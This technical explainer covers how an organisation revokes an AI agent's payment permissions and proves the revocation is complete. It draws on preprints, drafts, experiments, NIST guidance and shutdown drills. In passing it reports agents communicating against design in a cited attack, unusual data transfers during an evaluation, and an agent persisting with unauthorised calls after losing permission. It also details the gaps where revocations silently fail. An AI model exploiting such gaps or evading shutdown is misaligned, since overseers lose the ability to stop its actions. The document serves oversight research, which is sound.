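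Some services can never receive the positive verdict. If a bank offers no list of pending payments, no fence and no expiry time, an outside observer cannot tell whether it holds a delayed payment. Any method of deciding will sometimes be wrong, so the verdict should be "indeterminate". A company that wants a better verdict has to choose a different bank or keep agents away from this one.

The protocol works only if every message under the old authority appears in the list that the ledger fixes at noon, and if no payment can bypass the services on the other list. A permanently unreachable service blocks the certificate forever.

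### Moving shared work to another sponsor

The sub-agent can still pay invoices under purchasing's authority, but its queued payments still carry the accounts agent's authority, so the fence will reject them unless somebody moves them to purchasing.

The protocol allows a payment to continue under purchasing's current authority if the recipient, amount and all other details stay the same. The system must make a new authorisation decision under that authority, replace the old authority in its record and issue a single-use receipt, all in one indivisible step. If purchasing's policy does not cover the invoice, the system denies the payment, which ends it.

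Changing the label on the payment would not be enough. Any work that grew out of the payment must also be switched separately. A payment that required approval from both accounts and purchasing cannot be switched, because there is nothing to switch it to.

### What the tests covered

In all 17 of the preprint's test cases, a working version of the protocol produced the expected outcome, which had been fixed in advance. In the central comparison, a worker program scheduled an effect before anyone intervened, acknowledged a cancellation and then tried to carry out the effect anyway.

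| Intervention | Runs | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation alone | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Old authority retired, no fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Old authority retired, with a fence | 2 | Rejected in both |
| The same, after a restart | 1 | Rejected |
| The same, from a process started before the retirement | 1 | Rejected |

In the single run without a fence, retiring the authority stopped new grants but did not block the scheduled effect, as the fence did when it was in place.

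A separately written checker reached the same result in all 17 cases. It also rejected all 44 records that the researchers had falsified, even though they had recalculated the digital fingerprints so that each record looked intact. The checker must therefore have detected errors in the logic of the events.

The tests ran on local software without outside providers such as a bank, queue service or MCP server, and the "effects" were entries in a file. They did not include token revocation or process exit as separate baselines, so the case against relying on those rests on argument rather than test results. There were few runs and their outcomes were fixed by design, so the results show only that the program does what its design requires. They do not show whether real payment services would supply the fences and receipts.

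### When revocation and payment race

A revocation and a payment may reach the payment service at almost the same time. *Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts* (Schrock, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, defines a signed revocation that anyone with the right key can verify offline. For one type of target, a claim to carry out a particular action, the draft requires the service to settle the revocation and the claim in one atomic step, so that one of them definitely comes first.

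If the revocation comes first, the service must refuse the payment. If the payment comes first, the service records the revocation as late. A late revocation prevents any further use of the permission, but staff may not relabel the payment as refused. If the payment's outcome is unknown, it stays marked as unknown until someone has evidence from the bank.

When the service cannot establish whether the revocation or the payment came first, it must refuse or return "indeterminate". It may not assume success, retry the payment or infer the order from timestamps alone. Suppose one machine records the revocation at 12:00:00.000 and another records the payment at 11:59:59.995. If either clock could be wrong by 10 milliseconds, those times do not show which came first.

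Schrock's rule seems stricter than the quiescence protocol about the four payments between noon and the fence. The protocol accepts them and issues receipts. Under Schrock's draft, a payment service would refuse such payments or classify them as indeterminate if it keeps revocations in a separate store with no shared atomic step. A receipt is probably enough for a supplier invoice, but when nobody can recover a payment, the company should prefer the stricter rule and accept that some legitimate payments will fail.

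### After an irreversible payment

Once the €900 has left the bank, neither a fence nor a revocation can bring it back. The only option left is compensation, a further action that tries to offset the first, such as asking the supplier for a refund. Schrock states that revocation authorises no compensating action and settles no question of liability, and Saha puts every reversal through the same checks as any other action. The accounts agent no longer has the right to pay, so it should not arrange the refund. The manager has to do it or authorise someone else.

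Compensation can also fail. Saha gives the examples of a recipient who has already moved the money on, a correction that cannot unsend the original message, and a rollback that cannot recall data somebody has read. Saha's rules therefore require human approval before an agent carries out any irreversible action. A policy author should not count an action as reversible if undoing it depends on a party outside the company's control.

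If nothing can offset the effect, the company can still disclose it. The manager needs a list of the payments that went out after noon, with any unknown outcomes marked as such. The company can compile this list from the receipts and late-revocation records, provided that nobody has recorded an uncertain payment as refused. It may also need to tell any outside party whose data the agent exposed.

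## How to tell that a revocation is complete

At 12:00:06 the manager's screen might show that the issuer has recorded the revocation and both receivers have acknowledged it, while four of the eight gateways are still letting payments through. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* proposes a stricter test of completion and measures what can go wrong when an operator relies on a weaker one.

### Six stages from decision to outcome

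The paper divides a revocation into six stages. A "guarded effect" is anything the withdrawn permission used to allow, which for the accounts agent means a payment.

| Stage | What has happened | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| C0, issuer committed | The issuer has recorded the revocation | The issuer |
| C1, queued | The transmitter has saved a signed event for sending | The transmitter |
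| C2, transport acknowledged | The receiver has acknowledged the event | The transmitter |
| C3, persisted | The receiver has verified the event and stored it durably | The receiver |
| C4, gateway enforced | Every gateway has durably installed the denial and issued a receipt | The gateways |
| C5, effect prevented | No guarded effect has come through any of these gateways in a stated period | The service where the effect would occur |

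A receipt at C4 records the gateway, the delegation, the event, the channel through which the denial arrived and the time the gateway applied it. Evidence for C5 must be independent of the gateway's own replies.

Let e be the withdrawn delegation, G(e) the gateways that might accept it, and W the observation window, the period during which somebody watches for effects. The revocation is complete when:

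```
Complete(e, W) = C0(e) and, for every gateway g in G(e),
                 C4(g, e) and C5(g, e, W)
```

C1 to C3 are absent because they show only that the message is on its way. A gateway could also install the denial from another source, such as a revocation log, even if no receiver has stored the event.

C4 and C5 are both necessary. If no payment goes out for ten minutes, the gateways may be refusing payments, or the agent may have had no invoices to pay. A gateway can also issue a receipt and still let a payment through because of a software fault.

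The formula covers one delegation at a time. If the sub-agent has no other sponsor, its right to pay also ends at noon, and the company needs to check separately whether the gateways have stopped honouring that right.

### Why delivery records cannot settle the matter

The paper proves that nobody who sees only the records up to C3 can tell whether a revocation is complete. The proof compares two possible runs of the same revocation:

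1. Both receivers store the noon event and pass it on. All eight gateways install the denial and refuse every payment.
2. Both receivers store the noon event, but the handoff from receiver 2 to gateway 7 fails. Gateway 7 still holds its old permit and lets through a payment, which commits at 12:00:20.

The records up to C3 are identical in the two runs, so any rule based on those records alone must give the same answer for both. "Complete" would be wrong for the second run, but if the answer is "not complete", the rule can never confirm that the revocation in the first run is complete. More detailed delivery logs would not help, because the two runs differ only after delivery.

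To tell that a revocation is complete, the company needs either evidence from C4 and C5 or a stronger assumption about the system, such as a guaranteed delivery time or gateways that fail closed. If every gateway enforces a limit on the age of its revocation data, the company knows, without any receipts, when the old permission must have stopped working. But this depends on each gateway being configured correctly, and a wrong setting on gateway 7 would not appear in the delivery records.

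### Cutting one receiver off from its gateways

The paper's main experiment, E-B24, reproduces on real machines the situation from the second run. Its layout resembles the company's, with a Keycloak login server, two receivers, A and B, and eight gateways, four to each receiver. The researchers used 16 rented machines in one region of Amazon's cloud and spread the gateways over three zones within it.

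The researchers replayed 225 tool calls, each of which created a file or a database row if a gateway let it through. The calls' identities came from recorded runs of an agent benchmark, but the researchers had not kept the original arguments, so they used these simple, reversible effects as stand-ins. They counted the files and rows directly on the machines that stored them.

Each of the experiment's 30 blocks compared normal delivery with a fault. To create the fault, the researchers added a firewall rule on receiver B that blocked only its messages to its four gateways. Keycloak could still reach the receiver, and calls could still reach the gateways and the services behind them. Half the blocks began with normal delivery and half with the fault, and a recovery phase followed each fault. In every phase, the researchers opened a real Keycloak session, logged out to trigger the revocation,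 waited for the gateways to reach the expected state and replayed all 225 calls.

| Phase | Event stored at receiver B | Receipts from B's gateways, per block | Calls allowed, of 6,750 | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal delivery | Yes | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Fault | Yes | 0 | 3,360 | 3,360 |
| Recovery | Yes | 4 | 0 | 0 |

During the fault, receiver B acknowledged and stored the event in every block, so a screen showing C2 and C3 would have looked the same as in normal delivery. Receiver B's gateways admitted 112 of the 225 calls in each block, and all 112 took effect. Once the researchers removed the firewall rule, the same gateways refused every call. A second run on 16 newly set-up machines produced the same totals.

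The 112 calls make up 49.78% of the total because of how the experiment was laid out. The researchers assigned calls to the gateways in turn, so each gateway got 28, and one gateway under receiver A got an extra call. Receiver B's four gateways therefore had 112 calls, and the researchers had calculated the percentage before the run. If each gateway had had its own receiver, the same fault would have admitted 28 or 29 calls, about an eighth of the total. The experiment does not show how often receivers lose contact with their gateways in practice.

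For the same reason, 60 identical blocks show that the set-up behaves consistently but are not 60 independent pieces of evidence. The replay also began only after the gateways had settled, so the totals exclude any calls that get through while a revocation is still propagating.

### Other software and a live agent

E-B24 used the researchers' own gateways, so E-B25 repeated the test with other people's software. One copy of Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source decision engine, controlled the file calls, and another controlled the database calls. Toxiproxy, a tool for simulating network faults, cut off updates to the file engine after the receiver had stored the event. All 112 file calls went through and took effect, while the database engine refused all 113 database calls. The 112 matches the earlier figure only because the set happened to contain 112 file calls. The test ran on one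 machine, with connecting code the researchers wrote.

E-B26 used tool calls generated by a live model. A coordinating agent directed two workers, which produced one file action and one database action. With the file gateway cut off, the file action took effect and the database action did not. Two actions show only that the set-up works with a model attached.

In E-B28 the agent could react to what happened. The researchers ran an unmodified agent from MCPMark, a benchmark of tool use, on ten file and database tasks with gpt-4.1-mini. They ran each task twice under each of three conditions: no revocation, an enforced revocation, and a revocation that the receivers stored but the gateways never got. The revocation came after the agent's first tool call had finished but before the agent received the result.

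With enforcement, 17 of the 20 runs made a total of 31 further calls. The gateways denied all of them, and no effects followed. Without enforcement, 18 of the 20 runs made a total of 344 further calls, all of which went through, and 16 of those runs caused a total of 145 effects.

The gap between 31 and 344 partly reflects how the agent behaved. It made about two further calls per run when the gateways refused it and about 19 when they did not, so the two totals come from different sets of attempts. A more persistent agent might try many more times after a refusal. The unauthorised changes in this test were also made by an agent that mostly failed its tasks, as only four of the 60 runs passed the benchmark's own check.

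The runs without enforcement also show why the absence of effects is weak evidence that a revocation is complete. In four of those 20 runs nothing changed, either because the agent stopped or because its later calls altered nothing. Somebody watching only for effects would have judged the revocation complete in all four, although the gateways would have allowed any change the agent attempted.

### A monitor that returns four verdicts

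The researchers turned the completion rule into a program. Before the observation window opens, an operator registers the revocation, the gateways, the calls for which outcomes are expected, and the start and end of the window. Nobody can change these afterwards or close the window early. The program then collects receipts, allow and deny decisions, and observations of effects, and rejects any record that contradicts one it already holds.

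It returns one of four verdicts. The last column of the table applies them to the company.

| Verdict | Evidence | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Complete for the stated scope | Every receipt and every expected outcome is in, the window has closed, and no call or effect got through | Close the case and keep the record |
| Partial enforcement | At least one receipt is missing, with no violation so far | Deliver the revocation by another route and hold payments from that gateway |
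| Indeterminate | Every receipt is in, but evidence about effects is missing | Get the missing record from the payment service or the bank |
| Violated | A gateway allowed a call, or a guarded effect occurred | Block the gateway and list the payments that went out |

A verdict of "violated" is permanent. If gateway 7 lets a payment through at 12:00:20 and sends its receipt at 12:00:30, the record moves on to C4 but the verdict remains "violated". To show that the leak has stopped, the company would have to open a new observation window and report on it separately.

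The paper lets each operator decide what happens to an agent's other work in the meantime. It suggests pausing new tool calls until the receipts arrive, checking each call live, or ending the affected part of the task.

In E-B27 the researchers tested the program on 14 prepared cases, including missing receipts, late receipts, contradictory records and a restart. It gave the expected result in all 14. They then used eight of the cases to compare three rules for declaring a revocation complete, in a set where only one revocation really was:

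- A rule that accepted storage at the receiver (C3) wrongly declared seven revocations complete.
- A rule that required a receipt from every gateway (C4) wrongly declared five complete. In three of them an effect had got through, in one the window was still open, and in one the evidence about effects was missing.
- The full rule made no mistakes.

These scores are weak evidence of how often each rule would fail in use. The researchers built the cases to make weak rules fail, and they used the full rule to define the right answers, so its score of eight out of eight was almost guaranteed. On this set, the C3 rule did no better than a rule that always answers "complete". The C4 rule's five errors are more informative because each shows a specific way a revocation can be incomplete after every gateway has confirmed it.

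Saving the evidence takes longer than reaching a verdict. With 225 calls across eight gateways, 95% of assessments took no more than 1.31 milliseconds, rising to 7.49 milliseconds for 1,024 gateways. The program stored eight receipts in 3.5 milliseconds but needed 3.8 seconds for 1,024, so the time per receipt rose from about 0.4 to 3.7 milliseconds. Storing 10,000 call outcomes took 10.2 seconds, or about a millisecond each. The company could ignore these delays, but a large fleet making more than about 1,000 calls a second would produce outcomes faster than this version can save them. The researchers suggest writing records in batches or using a different database.

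### Gateways nobody has listed

A revocation can be judged complete only for the gateways, calls and time window that the operator registered. For example, after an operator revokes an accounts agent's permission to pay invoices, all eight known gateways can send receipts and refuse every test call while the agent keeps paying invoices through an unlisted ninth. The payment service's records may reveal this if somebody checks all of the agent's payments, not just those made through the eight known gateways.

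The program also accepts the operator's evidence for C0 to C2 without checking it, and it depends on nobody having tampered with its stored records. The tests did not include a hijacked gateway that issues false receipts. Independent evidence about effects should expose such a gateway, but only after the gateway has let something through.

The experiments cover a narrow range of conditions. E-B24 used a single cloud region, one version of Keycloak whose event transmitter is still experimental, and one kind of network fault. The researchers wrote the code that withdraws a delegation after a Keycloak logout. They also carried out the second 16-machine run, and no independent group appears to have repeated the work, although they have published their data and scripts.

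The claim that delivery records cannot establish completion rests mainly on the proof, so it needs less support than a measured failure rate would. One counterexample is enough, and E-B24 supplies one on real machines. How much effort a company should put into closing the gap depends on how often handoffs fail, which nobody has measured.

### Writing a completion report

An operator can use the four verdicts without adopting the researchers' program. The paper recommends that a completion report identify the intended gateways, the receipts, the calls it covers, the observation window and the source of evidence about effects. For the noon withdrawal, a report might look like this:

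```
permission:  accounts agent, pay_invoice
withdrawn:   12:00:00
gateways:    8 listed, 7 receipts, gateway 7 missing
window:      12:00:10 to 12:10:00
test calls:  8 sent, 7 refused, 1 unanswered
effects:     none in the payment service's log
verdict:     partial enforcement
```

The program needs a list of expected calls, but a company cannot predict what an agent will try after losing its permission. E-B28 had to build the list from the calls the agent actually made, and treats the resulting verdicts as a weaker check for that reason. The company can instead make test calls, using the old permission to send a small payment through each gateway to an account it owns. These calls produce evidence from every gateway even when the agent is idle, and cost little if a payment goes through.

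The window has to run past the last receipt by at least the longest delay in the system, because payments permitted earlier may still be queued. If the last receipt arrives at 12:00:05, a payment that a gateway permitted just before then can spend 40 seconds in the queue and commit at 12:00:45. A window that closes at 12:00:30 would miss it, and the report would read "complete". For a payment scheduled for the end of the month, no practical window is long enough, and the company has to rely on a fence at the payment service.

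The start of the window is a policy choice. If the window opens at noon, the first queued payment to go out makes the verdict "violated". If it opens at 12:00:10, after the fence is in place, the four payments that went out before the fence fall outside the window. Either choice can be reasonable, but the company should set the start in advance and list any earlier payments separately, so that nobody can hide a payment by moving the start to a later time.

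### Rehearsing the stop

A company that waits for a real incident to produce its first completion report may find out too late that it cannot collect the receipts. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, an opinion article, calls for a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop and then checks that it has lost access to systems and is no longer doing anything. The article recommends running the drill on agents working together. A drill with a single agent could not reveal communication between agents, which occurred in an attack the article cites. In that July 2026 attack on the software platform Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have worked separately exchanged messages, and about 700 joined in.

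Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, gives a more detailed procedure for network operators. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a queued vendor notice and a queued account update, then withdraws permission halfway through. Somebody independently checks whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded it all. Tsipursky also has the operator withdraw permission before the agent's credential is due to expire, because expiry could otherwise block the agent and make a failed revocation look successful.

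Both articles argue from examples and report no drills that anyone has run. E-B24 suggests an important addition to them. With normal delivery, the gateways refused all 6,750 calls in each of the two runs, so a company that rehearsed only on a healthy network would have passed every time and learned nothing about the fault. A drill for the finance company could therefore go as follows:

1. Create a test accounts agent and a test sub-agent whose credentials last at least an hour, and a supplier account that the company owns.
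2. Make a small payment through each of the eight gateways and confirm that it arrives. Without this step, a later absence of payments might only mean that the test was broken.
3. Start a longer batch, with some payments in the queue and some assigned to the sub-agent.
4. Block receiver 2's messages to gateways 5 to 8, then withdraw the test agent's right to pay.
5. Try the old credentials of both agents at every gateway, and use the supplier account to find out which payments arrived and when.
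6. Compare the results with the completion report, then restore the connection and repeat the test.

The drill tests the report as well as the gateways. If gateways 5 to 8 still accept payments but the report reads "complete", the company has a serious problem even though it has lost no money.

The company should also record the time between the withdrawal and the last payment. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about defence, argues that people have lost control of an operation when they can't stop unauthorised actions within the time the mission requires. In one example, the UK's AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers during a cyber evaluation on 28 July, then stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. An hour may be a good response time for a research institute, but the accounts agent could make 1,800 payments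 in that time.

If 30 independent revocation drills under realistic conditions all succeed, the failure rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The company will probably learn more by deliberately breaking one connection at a time than by repeating the same successful test.

### Confirming containment before a restart

US agencies have begun to ask for such checks. On 16 October 2026 the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with advanced AI agents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little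 supervision, but the agencies say they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

The agencies recommend building ways to quickly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity, and running drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. Their seventh practice is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, this means checking that monitors, logs, shutdown mechanisms, and network and permission restrictions all work before a restart. The operator should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it, and document the remaining risk. The summary lists revoking credentials that the agent accessed and pausing similar agents as response steps, but it mentions no test for when a revocation is complete.

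TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, criticises the guidance for leaving identities, OAuth grants and API tokens off its list of what organisations should monitor. The list covers the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network. Mitiga has a commercial interest in this criticism, but it matters for revocation because a token that still works after being revoked may look like ordinary traffic at those layers. The guidance also excludes incidents in which hostile text steers the agent, because it treats those actions as instructed. The finance company would need the same checks for both kinds of incident, since a wrongly paid invoice costs the same whatever caused it.

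NIST appears to regard this area as unfinished. Its report on a May 2026 workshop, described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, lists credential revocation and containment based on an agent's permissions as areas that need more attention. Workshop participants noted that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can reach several tools and services. NIST also plans to update its general incident response guide to cover AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

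The seventh practice would apply to the finance company at 14:00, when the manager wants to let the accounts agent pay invoices again. If the noon report read "violated" because receiver 2 had lost contact with its gateways, a successful test payment would show only that payments work. The company should first block the same connection, withdraw a test agent's permission to pay, and confirm that gateways 5 to 8 now refuse its payments.

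## What a refusal code says

In the last check before the restart, gateways 5 to 8 refuse the test agent's payments. The revocation may have worked, but if the blocked connection has also cut those gateways off from the decision point, they may be refusing every payment from every agent, regardless of the revocation. Someone who sees only "denied" cannot tell which happened.

### Six meanings of "denied"

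A gateway may refuse an accounts agent's request to pay an invoice because the agent never had the right to pay it, because the manager withdrew that right, or because the agent's token expired. The day's budget may also be spent, or the amount may need a person's approval. The gateway may also refuse because it couldn't reach the decision point, in which case no decision was made.

Each case needs a different response. If the agent treats every refusal as temporary and retries every two seconds, it makes 1,800 useless calls in the hour after a revocation. If it treats every refusal as final, a ten-second network fault leaves an invoice unpaid until somebody notices. The company's staff also need to know which case applies, because the finance manager deals with a spent budget and an engineer deals with an unreachable decision point.

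### Older codes

HTTP, the protocol behind the web, has two status codes for refusals of this kind. A server returns 401 when a request lacks valid credentials, for example because its token has expired, and 403 when it understands the request but refuses it. A 403 could mean that the agent never had the right to pay, that the manager has withdrawn that right, that the budget is spent or that the payment needs approval.

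OAuth has more specific codes, but they do not separate expiry from revocation, the distinction that matters most here. A server that rejects an access token returns `invalid_token` whether the token has expired or its owner has revoked it. The client may then request a new token. If the issuer refuses because the underlying grant has expired or been revoked, it returns `invalid_grant` in either case.

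XACML, a policy language from the standards body OASIS, distinguishes a refusal from a failure to decide. Its decisions are Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (no rule covers the request) and Indeterminate (the evaluation failed). A status code can give the cause, such as a missing attribute. A decision can also include obligations that the enforcement point must carry out.

The IETF's RFC 9457 (2023) defines a common format for HTTP errors, called problem details. One field identifies the type of problem, and others hold a title, the status code and an explanation for people. The format has a place for a refusal code but doesn't include a list of authorisation codes.

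### Verdicts in AADP

Saha's draft protocol, AADP, has such a list. The company would have one logical decision point and any number of enforcement points, all under the same rules. Saha takes this division and the idea of obligations from XACML. Each answer contains a verdict, which determines what the gateway must do, and a reason code, which explains why.

| Verdict | What the gateway must do |
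|---|---|
| `permit` | Carry out the action, then report the outcome exactly once |
| `deny` | Not act |
| `propose` | Not act, and pass on an approval number so that a person can decide |
| `dry_run` | Not act, though it may simulate the action |
| `observe` | Let the agent read; no report needed |
| `replay` | Follow the earlier verdict on the same request, and not act again |

A simple gateway may support only `permit` and `deny`, but it must then treat `propose` and `dry_run` as refusals.

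The draft is inconsistent about `replay`. It lists `replay` as a verdict, but a later rule requires the decision point to answer a repeated request with the original verdict and reason. The field that marks an answer as a repeat is optional, so a gateway that received a second `permit` for the same payment would have to recognise the repeat from the request number.

A gateway can also refuse an action that the decision point has permitted. AADP defines four obligations that a permit can carry: to report the result, to keep what is needed to undo the action, to act before a deadline, and to run the action in isolation. If a gateway receives an obligation it does not recognise, it must not act, and it reports "not_attempted" with the name of the obligation. The decision point's record still shows a permit with the reason `passed`, although the gateway blocked the action.

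### Twelve reason codes

Every verdict must have exactly one reason. The draft lists twelve codes, grouped here by meaning:

| Group | Code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No objection | `passed` | Every check succeeded |
| | `observe` | The action is a read |
| | `dry_run` | The action is in rehearsal mode |
| Global stop | `kill_switch` | Somebody has stopped everything |
| No usable rule or request | `default_deny` | No policy exists for this type of action |
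| | `malformed` | The decision point cannot read or validate the request |
| Limit reached | `bounds` | A value, such as the amount, is outside its permitted range |
| | `budget_exhausted` | A budget of money or another quantity is spent |
| | `rate_exhausted` | The agent has used up its number of actions for the period |
| Person needed | `tier_confirm` | Policy requires approval for this action |
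| | `effect_floor` | This class of effect needs stricter treatment than the action's own setting |
| | `no_compensating_command` | The action has no registered way to reverse it |

The last group depends on AADP's four levels of autonomy. Level 0 covers reads, level 1 reversible actions that may run automatically, level 2 automatic actions within a budget, and level 3 actions that need approval. An answer gives the level configured for the action and the level that applies after all checks. In Saha's example, a €4,000 transfer is configured at level 2 but rises to level 3 after the checks, so the verdict is `propose` and the reason is `effect_floor`. After a person approves the transfer, the gateway or the decision point starts a fresh decision under a new request number. If somebody triggers the stop switch in the meantime, the new answer is a denial with the reason `kill_switch`, despite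 the approval.

When a budget or rate limit is the cause, the answer should include an object with details. Adapted to an €820 invoice, part of the answer could look like this:

```
"verdict": "deny",
"reason":  "budget_exhausted",
"budget": {
  "name":      "payments.daily",
  "dimension": "EUR",
  "limit":     "10000.00",
  "remaining": "340.00",
  "window":    "24h"
}
```

The `dimension` can be any unit, such as euros, model tokens or calls. Amounts are written as text to avoid rounding errors. The agent could use this answer to pay a €300 invoice first. It could not work out when to retry the larger invoice, because the object gives the length of the period but not when it ends.

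If the decision point cannot read a request, it must return a denial with the code `malformed`. If it crashed or returned a network error instead, each gateway would have to interpret the failure, and one might let the payment through. For the same reason, a denial has the HTTP status 200, which normally means success, because the decision point has returned a decision. Status codes from 400 upwards are for faults in the exchange itself.

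A refusal code can also lead someone to look for an error in a correct request when the fault is in the system that refused it. Saha's draft requires amounts in a request to be written as text, but the reference implementation, onedoor, currently refuses text amounts when it checks a numeric limit, including the amount in the draft's own example.

### The missing code for revocation

The September 2026 table has no code for a revoked grant. If the manager's withdrawal removes the payments policy, the decision point returns `default_deny`, the same code as for an action that was never allowed. `kill_switch` would be wrong because it means that everything has stopped. Saha leaves standing permissions to the identity and token layer above AADP, which may explain the gap. But a gateway that finds a permit revoked at execution has no code for that either, and reports `not_attempted`, as it would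 for an expired permit.

The company can fill the gap with its own code, because AADP allows extra codes that begin with "x-", a supplier's name and a dot, such as `x-acme.revoked`. Other organisations would have no agreed meaning for it, though, unless somebody registered a common code. The draft proposes a public registry of codes, in which each entry should state the verdicts the code may accompany.

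The following six codes are illustrative, written for the running example, and do not come from any standard. They cover cases that AADP's twelve codes leave out or merge.

| Code | What has happened | Component that reports it | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| `never_granted` | Nobody has given the agent this right | Decision point | Ask the manager, once |
| `revoked` | The manager has withdrawn the right | Gateway or decision point | Stop |
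| `expired` | The token has reached its end time | Gateway | Renew |
| `revocation_state_too_old` | The gateway's revocation data is past its age limit | Gateway | Wait |
| `decision_point_unreachable` | The gateway needs a decision and cannot get one | Gateway | Wait, and alert staff if it lasts |
| `revoked_before_commit` | A gateway permitted the payment, but the right ended before the money moved | Payment service | Stop, and list the invoice as unpaid |

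In AADP, only the decision point issues reason codes, but four of these six come from a gateway or the payment service. The company would therefore need all three components to use the same list.

The table also assumes that the system keeps records of revoked permissions. A system that deletes a permission when the manager revokes it cannot later distinguish `revoked` from `never_granted`. A gateway may delete its record of a revocation once the permission's token would have expired, and will then return `expired`. The agent will then try to renew, so the issuer has to keep its record of the revocation for longer than the gateways do.

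### Codes for a late revocation

`revoked_before_commit` corresponds to `E_REVOKED_AT_FINALITY` in Zheng and Yang's *CONTINUITY*, which rechecks authority at the service that commits an effect. Their code means that somebody revoked a grant or permit after an earlier control had admitted the action. When they switched this check off in a test, a revoked grant led to a harmful effect in all four simulated areas, from email to payments.

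The code does not distinguish a revoked grant from a revoked permit, so the company would want two codes. If the manager has withdrawn the accounts agent's whole right to pay, the agent should stop. If somebody has cancelled the permit for one invoice, perhaps because the supplier changed the invoice, the agent could request a new permit.

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), a preprint, describes a similar design with an even less specific code. The system decides whether an agent may use a new resource it has obtained, such as a rented machine or a login credential. It gives version numbers, called epochs, to facts such as policies, identities and revocations. If an epoch changes between the permit and the effect, the system refuses with the code `EFFECT_COMMIT_RACE`. That describes the mechanism accurately, but the manager's withdrawal and a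 routine policy update would presumably produce the same code.

Zheng and Yang separate refusals that a person could resolve from final ones. If an invoice amount comes from an unvalidated outside document, their system escalates instead of denying the action. It can then request a validated source, a narrower confirmation from the user, or approval for the exact action. A false signature or a revoked grant is a hard failure. In their tests, the system escalated all 200 tasks with an unvalidated field, and no action took effect.

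### Which reason to name

At 12:06 the accounts agent tries again, through a gateway whose revocation list is 70 seconds old, past its 60-second limit. The agent's token expired at 12:05, and the list already shows that its authorisation was withdrawn at noon. The gateway could correctly return `revoked`, `expired` or `revocation_state_too_old`, but each code leads to different behaviour.

When several reasons block a payment, the gateway should return the one that would still block it if the others were fixed. Here that is `revoked`, because neither a new token nor an updated list would restore the permission. An old list is sufficient for this answer if the company never restores revoked permissions and issues new ones instead. If the list did not show the revocation, the gateway should return `expired` so that the agent contacts the issuer, which has current information. Waiting for the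 gateway's list to update would leave the token expired.

Zhu and Wang (2026) apply a related principle in another preprint, *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*. Their system compares an agent's stated basis for a tool call with facts that the server holds, then allows the call, denies it or sends it to a person for review. A missing fact makes only the checks that depend on it "unknown". The call goes to review if missing facts are the only problem, but a contradiction in any other check still leads to denial, so people don't have to review calls that the system already has grounds to reject.

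AADP fixes part of the order in which checks are made. The decision point must check the stop switch first, and it must check the permitted range of each value before it asks a person for approval. A €50,000 payment that exceeds its range is therefore refused with the code `bounds` and never reaches the manager as a proposal. But the draft sets no explicit order for the range and budget checks when a payment exceeds both. It requires two decision points with the same information to reach the same verdict, but does not require them to give the same reason.

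### 1,473 refusals with an unclear reason

In the preprint *RUNTIMETICKETS*, Gao, Liu and He (2026) had to work out the reasons for their system's refusals after the fact. The system protects agents that load Skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts from other developers. The machine's operator, called the host, fixes a general grant of what any task may send and to whom. Before each task, a language model proposes a narrower "ticket" with the recipient, content type and amount the task needs. Ordinary software then checks everything the agent tries to send.

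The software recorded the same reason, in effect "not granted", whether the host had never allowed a request or the ticket had left it out. The remedy differs: in the first case the host would have to extend its grant, and in the second somebody would have to revise the ticket. Gao and colleagues therefore ran each refusal through a separate program that compared it with the host's grant. The 1,473 refusals divide like this:

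| Deciding rule | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Outside the host's grant | 798 |
| Within the host's grant, but left out of the ticket | 206 |
| Content failed validation | 395 |
| Amount over the limit | 73 |
| Content unreadable | 1 |

The last four rows are ticket rules and add up to 675. The first two rows shared the unclear reason, so it applied to 1,004 refusals, or 68% of the total.

Some requests broke several ticket rules at once. For these, Gao and colleagues set a tie-break in advance: the program reports the content check only if no other ticket rule would refuse the request, and otherwise reports the other rule. The 395 refusals therefore include only requests that failed the content check and no other ticket rule, so the number of requests with invalid content may be higher.

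The reconstruction worked because the ticket could not change after a run started and the system kept every decision. A company that overwrites its policies would have nothing to compare an old refusal with.

A system can also return every reason for a refusal. Zheng and Yang's verifier collects all the codes that apply instead of stopping at the first, which makes its decisions easier to audit. Collecting every code takes more work per refusal, and a single fault may cause several checks to fail. The agent also can't tell from a list of five codes what to do next. The company could name one main reason in the answer and keep the full list in its log, which would also limit what a hostile party learns from a refusal.

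### What codes add to a test

A test that checks only whether a payment failed can pass for the wrong reason. To test the fence at the payment service, the company would queue a payment, withdraw the permission and expect the service to reject the payment. If the payment reaches the gateway a second late, the gateway refuses it and the test passes, although the payment never reached the fence. A test that requires the code `revoked_before_commit` from the payment service would fail in this case, prompting someone to investigate.

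In their tests of acquired resources, Zhu and Wang count a case as correct only if the refusal happens at the expected phase and has the expected code. All 40 unsafe cases met both conditions. Of the refusals, 25 came when the system decided whether to activate the resource, five on delivery and ten when an effect was about to commit. The preprint specifies both the system and the expected codes, so the perfect score shows that the program follows its design but gives little evidence about attacks that Zhu and Wang did not anticipate.

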